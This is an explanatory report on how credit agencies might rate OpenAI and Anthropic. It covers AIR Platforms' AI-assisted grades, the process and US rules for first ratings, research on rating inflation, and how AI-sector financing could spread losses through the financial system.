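Some lenders have already had to value OpenAI's shares as collateral. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, sought a $10 billion loan secured on its shares in the company. The loan reportedly shrank to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value a private company. These lenders cared mainly about what they could sell the shares for, so their caution is little evidence of whether OpenAI would repay its own debts. A stock market listing would give lenders a market price for the shares.

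Estimates of OpenAI's value still vary widely. In October, according to 许, investors expected an IPO valuation of more than $2 trillion. By December OpenAI was trying to raise private money at $1.25 trillion. Because OpenAI has large losses, its valuation affects how easily it could repay lenders by selling more shares. Raising $50 billion would give new investors nearly 4% of the company at the lower valuation and about 2.4% at the higher one.

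The only published letter grade for OpenAI appears to come from AIR Platforms, a New York start-up with ten employees that uses AI to rate companies. Its chief executive, Glenn Carvajal, spent 12 years at Moody's. Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026) reports that AIR rated OpenAI BB+ and Anthropic BBB, which is one notch above the grade the two companies' bankers were seeking.

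AIR did not have either company's full accounts, so it gathered public information, used AI to estimate the missing figures and ran the results through a credit model. It estimated that EBITDA was 5.4% of revenue at Anthropic and minus 33.3% at OpenAI. The median for seven large technology companies was 43.3%.

Later figures suggest that AIR was too pessimistic about Anthropic's profits. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, and its adjusted EBITDA margin, which adds back depreciation, would be higher. But AIR made its estimate about two weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, so the estimate may leave out much of what the company had promised to spend.

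AIR's estimate for OpenAI looks much too generous. An EBITDA margin of minus 33.3% would mean a loss of $3.3 billion on the $10 billion of revenue reported for the third quarter. OpenAI's reported adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Depreciation would have to account for the other $7.6 billion, which is hard to believe for a company that rents most of its computing. The periods and definitions may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

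AIR also disagrees with S&P about Oracle, which AIR rates below investment grade. On AIR's scale, Anthropic is therefore at least two notches safer than Oracle, the company whose S&P grade the bankers wanted to match. AIR's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI is easier to accept than its grades, because the two companies' reported profits and losses support the ranking. AIR's model would probably have produced a grade below BB+ for OpenAI if it had used the company's reported third-quarter loss.

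## Can bankers sway a rating, and what follows if it is wrong?

Bankers can help a company make its case to a rating agency, but a committee of the agency's analysts decides the grade by vote. One well-known study of corporate bonds suggests that competition among agencies for business has raised ratings by up to about half a notch, but another finds no such effect. Even half a notch could matter to Anthropic, which KBRA placed one notch below investment grade.

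### How a company gets its first rating

A company seeking its first rating often hires an adviser before it approaches an agency. Treasury Today notes that the adviser is often the bank that will sell the company's bonds. Large banks have rating specialists who work out different borrowing plans and help with the presentation slides, according to the Association for Financial Professionals' *Keys to Managing Rating Agency Relationships*. Independent firms with no bonds to sell offer similar advice.

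The company can then ask for a confidential preliminary view. Moody's sells an "Indicative Rating", its opinion, as of one date, of the grade a company would probably get if it borrowed. S&P Global Ratings' *Ratings Evaluation Service* assesses how plans supplied by a company would affect its credit. For example, a company could compare borrowing $20 billion with borrowing $50 billion. Investors see the answers only if the company shares them.

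To get a formal rating, a company agrees to pay a fee and usually gives the agency forecasts that the public doesn't see. Its senior managers meet the lead analyst, who studies the company and recommends a rating to a committee. According to Moody's *Procedures and Methodologies Used to Determine Credit Ratings*, the lead analyst votes first, each voting member has one vote and the majority decides. The committee's membership and votes stay secret.

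A first rating usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *The Rating Process*, a training page for would-be bankers from IB Interview Questions. If Anthropic started the formal process only when it listed on 19 November, its ratings would be due between mid-December and mid-January. The lack of a published rating in early December is therefore weak evidence that an agency has refused one. But the bankers had reportedly been talking to the agencies since September, so the process may have started earlier.

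Before publication, the company can check the draft announcement for factual errors and confidential information. At Moody's it can appeal only if it has important new information, and appeals are rare.

A company can also keep a disappointing first rating private. Moody's commits to publishing a rating over a company's objection only when the company already has a published rating. Anthropic could therefore ask all three main agencies for ratings and publish the two best, which would be enough to get its bonds into Bloomberg's investment-grade index. However, Moody's reserves the right to rate a company without being asked, for example because the company has a lot of debt or is a new type of borrower. Anthropic now publishes accounts, which Moody's could use for such a rating.

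### What US rules forbid

Companies and their banks are supposed to argue their case. The Association of Corporate Treasurers warns companies not to assume that analysts have absorbed the information they received, or explained it properly to the rating committee. A banker who argues that Anthropic's cash deserves more weight is engaging in ordinary advocacy, even if the Financial Times calls it lobbying. Advocacy becomes improper when someone offers the agency or its analysts a benefit for a better rating, or threatens them.

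| Conduct | Under US rules |
|---|---|
| A bank gives analysts forecasts and comparisons with similar companies | Allowed |
| A company asks several agencies for preliminary views, then hires the ones it prefers | Allowed |
| An agency refuses to rate a company unless it buys another service | Forbidden |
| An analyst helps negotiate the fee for a rating | Forbidden |
| An agency advises a company on how to arrange its debts, then rates it | Forbidden |
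| An agency rates a client that supplied at least 10% of its revenue in the previous year | Forbidden |
| An analyst accepts gifts, apart from minor items at business meetings worth up to $25 | Forbidden |

The 10% limit and the ban on tying a rating to another purchase come from the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007), which carried out a 2006 act of Congress. The ban on tying, Rule 17g-6, also covers preliminary assessments, according to FindLaw. In 2009 the SEC added the bans on negotiating fees, advising rated companies and accepting gifts. In 2014 it prohibited anyone involved in an agency's sales or marketing from taking part in its ratings. It also required agencies to review an analyst's past work if the analyst leaves for a company they rated.

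S&P Global Ratings says that its analysts aren't allowed to know the commercial terms of a deal and that their pay doesn't depend on the ratings they give. SEC staff inspect the agency at least once a year.

These rules leave companies and their bankers plenty of room to seek a better rating. An agency can't design a company's borrowing plan, but it can assess any plan the company brings, so a bank can submit four versions and learn which one gets the best grade. A company can also take its business to a more generous agency. The 2006 act bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings, so an agency that gives an honest but overoptimistic grade breaks no rule.

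Nothing in the September reports describes forbidden conduct.

### Who pays, and what the banks could earn

The rated company pays the agency, which gives the agency a reason to please it. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) points out that the main alternative, charging investors, also creates a conflict, because investors may want to influence the grade. Charging investors also limits access to the ratings to subscribers.

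The SEC lets companies pay the agencies that rate them, as long as the agencies disclose and manage the conflict of interest. The SEC's *Rule 17g-5 Supporting Statement* distinguishes such manageable conflicts from prohibited ones. Each agency must also send the SEC a list of its largest clients by revenue, including any underwriter (a bank that sells securities for others) that brings in as much revenue as those clients, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). A bank that arranges hundreds of bond sales a year may matter more to an agency than any one borrower.

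If an agency charged 0.05% of the value of each bond it rates, it would earn $25 million on $50 billion of Anthropic bonds, less than 1% of the roughly $3.8 billion that Moody's earned from ratings in 2024. That is a small reward for risking its reputation. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, to settle government claims over their mortgage ratings. An agency has more to gain from the AI sector as a whole, since dozens of companies and data-centre financing vehicles need ratings.

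The banks have more at stake. Underwriters often earn around 0.4% on investment-grade bonds and 1% or more on junk bonds, but the junk market could probably absorb only about $20 billion from a company like Anthropic at first. That would bring in $200 million in fees at 1%, while a $100 billion investment-grade programme would bring in $400 million at 0.4%. The agencies know that an adviser expecting to sell those bonds has a good reason to argue for BBB-.

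### What inquiries found about mortgage ratings

The worst modern failure of credit ratings involved bonds backed by American home loans. In July 2007 the agencies began downgrading hundreds of them, including some rated AAA, as Pengelly reported at the time in *Ratingagenturen unter Beschuss*.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the 2008 crisis, used Moody's as a case study. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. The commission's 2011 report blamed flawed models, pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. A Senate subcommittee reported the same year that rating agencies had cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk.

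Neither inquiry could measure how much of the error came from pressure and how much from honest mistakes about house prices. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) gets closer by comparing the ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of bonds and loans cut into layers, with the results of one leading agency's own model. The agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its model supported, and the deals that looked worst in the model tended to get the biggest increases. Deals with bigger increases later suffered worse downgrades.

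A downgrade does not by itself mean that investors lose money, though. Ospina and Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) followed the payments on privately issued mortgage securities to the end of 2013 and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average. That is a large loss for AAA debt, but the securities were far from worthless. Many investors lost much more because they sold in the panic, or because they had bought with borrowed money and were forced to sell.

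Corporate ratings leave less room for this kind of failure. A bank could rearrange a pool of mortgages until a layer of it just qualified for AAA, and a few banks supplied most of the deals. Nobody can rearrange a company like Anthropic that way, but the vehicles that buy its chips do divide their debt into senior and junior layers, and arrangers can adjust the size of each layer to get the grade they want.

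### Does pressure affect corporate ratings?

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test whether agencies inflate ratings to keep clients. Between the mid-1990s and 2006, Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, but faster in some industries than in others. If agencies do inflate ratings to keep clients, those from Moody's and S&P should have risen most in the industries where Fitch had grown most.

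When Fitch's market share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between industries and years, ratings were between a tenth of a notch and half a notch higher. Ratings also predicted defaults less accurately, and their correlation with bond yields weakened by about a third. If the companies had simply become safer, their ratings should have risen without becoming less informative.

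Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings once they allowed for differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed from the rest in other ways that affected ratings.

A change in who paid for ratings provides another test. Moody's began charging companies for corporate bond ratings in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie's *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) compared the two agencies' grades on 797 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged companies, its grades were higher on average. After S&P began charging companies too, its grades rose to match, mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a difference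 between industries can't explain the result.

There is also evidence that rating agencies resist pressure from clients. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2003) examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If agencies delayed bad news to please valuable clients, those clients' bond prices should have fallen more than usual before a downgrade. The paper found no such pattern and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

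Regulation seems to have made the rating agencies more cautious, perhaps too cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue or penalize them for inaccurate ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) found that after the act passed, the odds of a speculative-grade rating rose by roughly a fifth for otherwise similar corporate bonds. The agencies also gave more low ratings to companies that did not go on to default. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which gave Moody's and S&P more reputation to protect.

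These results can be reconciled because agencies want both fees and a reputation for accuracy, and which matters more depends on how much competition they face and how likely they are to be penalized for a mistake. Even the largest estimate here is about half a notch. That could lift a BB+ company to BBB- if the rating committee was already divided, but it wouldn't make a clearly speculative borrower, such as OpenAI with its reported losses, investment grade.

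### The warnings about OpenAI and Anthropic

GlobalCapital responded to the lobbying report by comparing the situation to 2008. It expects pressure on the agencies to adopt new measures for the AI developers in place of "boring old free cashflow and leverage". It also admits that the trade press was no wiser last time. In January 2007, it questioned the AAA rating on one exotic product in an article that otherwise praised CDOs.

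Bilanz's *Rating-Agenturen riskieren den nächsten Vertrauensbruch* (2026), a comment by the Swiss business journalist Marcel Speiser, is harsher. Speiser calls the banks' campaign financial explosive and fears that pension funds will be collateral damage. He argues that ratings are valuable when they rest on hard facts, and that agencies that grade to suit companies and their advisers are gambling with investors' money. That standard is sound, but Speiser wrote two days after the first reports and had no evidence that any agency had yielded to pressure.

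Both critics can point to the agencies' record. In *Rating-Agenturen* (2013), Kotz and Schäfer counted three serious financial crises since the late 1990s in which rating agencies played a considerable part, and judged the agencies fallible and overstretched. The Information argues that stock exchanges, accountants and rating agencies have become ineffective because the companies they judge pay them.

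GlobalCapital also makes the best argument against its own comparison, which is that few people noticed the weaknesses in mortgage lending as they slowly built up, whereas thousands of commentators have pointed out the dangers of the AI boom. An analyst who overrates Anthropic can't later claim not to have known about them. But public debate about a risk doesn't reduce it, and although Anthropic's promise to spend $900.9 billion is public, nobody knows what its revenue will be in 2029.

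By early December 2026 the agencies had not visibly given in to pressure from bankers. S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, and guidance from the main agencies had reportedly led Blackstone to expect a speculative-grade rating for Anthropic. But all three agencies rated SpaceX investment grade, relying on forecasts of profits it had yet to earn. Those ratings show that the agencies can be persuaded by forecasts of growth when a company also has plenty of cash, though they don't show that banks influenced the decision.

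### If the rating is too high

An investor who trusts an inflated rating accepts too little interest for the risk. Suppose Anthropic sold $50 billion of bonds at a typical BBB price but was as risky as an average BB company. If defaults matched their long-run rates and lenders lost 60 cents on the dollar in a default, expected losses over five years would be about $1.8 billion, instead of the $450 million implied by a BBB rating. An American life insurer that held the bonds at BBB- would also have less than half the capital against them that the rules require for BB bonds.

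Investors don't have to trust the rating. 鲍 notes that SpaceX's bonds traded at wider spreads than their grades implied, by about 0.4 percentage points on its ten-year bonds at issue. On $50 billion of bonds, that extra yield would pay investors $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years, which would cover most of the $1.35 billion of extra expected losses in the example. But an index fund must buy the bonds at whatever price other investors set, and an insurer's required capital depends on the rating, not the spread.

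The larger danger comes when an agency corrects its mistake. Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich's *The Effect of Bond Rating Agency Announcements on Bond and Stock Prices* (1992) found that bonds lost about 1.3% on average, beyond general market movements, when Moody's or S&P announced a downgrade. The sample, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, included downgrades of every kind.

A cut to speculative grade can do more damage because some owners have to sell. *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2011) used insurers' trading records to show that those with less spare capital were more likely to sell after such a cut. The bonds most exposed to this selling fell in price and later recovered part of the loss, which suggests that the sales had pushed prices below what the bonds were worth. The effect was larger when the insurance industry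 as a whole was under strain. But *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, 2012) found little evidence that such selling pushed prices down, after separating its effect from that of the bad news that often accompanies a downgrade.

If the yield on a ten-year bond paying 6% rose to 7% after a downgrade, its price would fall by about 7%, or $3.5 billion on $50 billion of bonds. An AI developer's bonds could fall further than most, because few past downgrades involved so much debt from one company, and because an agency would probably downgrade Anthropic during a slump in AI, when buyers of risky debt would already be nervous. The company would also lose its access to cheap borrowing when it was short of cash.

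### If the rating is too low

A company with an unfairly low rating pays too much interest or borrows less than it should. For Anthropic, the extra interest on its chip debts could reach about $1.8 billion a year. If it deserves investment grade and doesn't get it, some of that money pays lenders and suppliers for risks that are smaller than they appear.

It would also keep depending on its suppliers. As long as developers need guarantees, chipmakers can ask for exclusive sales in return, as Nvidia did in Ohio. A promising competitor to Nvidia might lose orders because it couldn't afford to guarantee a customer's rent, and some sound data centres might never open.

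It is hard to tell when a rating is too low. Most BB companies repay their debts, so repayment doesn't show that the agency was wrong, whereas a default exposes a rating that was too high. GlobalCapital points out that the agencies will get plenty of blame if they grant a high grade that proves mistaken, but no thanks for refusing one. Together with Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's results, this suggests that the agencies could err toward caution with a company as prominent as Anthropic, despite the fees.

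### How losses could spread

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that this financing was tying different parts of the financial system more closely together, making trouble in one part increasingly likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and stresses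 that the figure measures their obligations, not expected losses. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, but they are the customers for much of what those companies are building.

Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have warned that insurers and private credit funds are increasingly exposed to the largest cloud companies through off-balance-sheet debt, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). If demand for AI fell and Anthropic stopped paying rent on its chips, its junior lenders would lose money first, followed by Broadcom, the guarantor. If OpenAI failed too, Oracle could lose half its order book, and a one-notch downgrade by S&P would make Oracle's bonds junk.

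Pension funds that had never lent to an AI developer could therefore lose money on Broadcom and Oracle bonds. The Bank adds that investors with heavy losses on shares might sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their own borrowing. Those sales would raise interest rates for borrowers with no connection to AI.

So far this hasn't happened. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November. Hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing made some of the falls worse, but the Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited. It warned that a more severe shock could be different.

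A mistaken rating in either direction could make this problem worse. If the agencies rate the developers too low, the guarantees continue and tie the companies more closely together. If the ratings are too high, suppliers can withdraw their guarantees, and pension funds and insurers take on the risk directly. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI, for example, would end if OpenAI received a satisfactory rating, and Nvidia's report mentions no way for it to return after a downgrade. Lenders to the Ohio project could then be left with a downgraded borrower and without Nvidia's promise of up to $105 billion.
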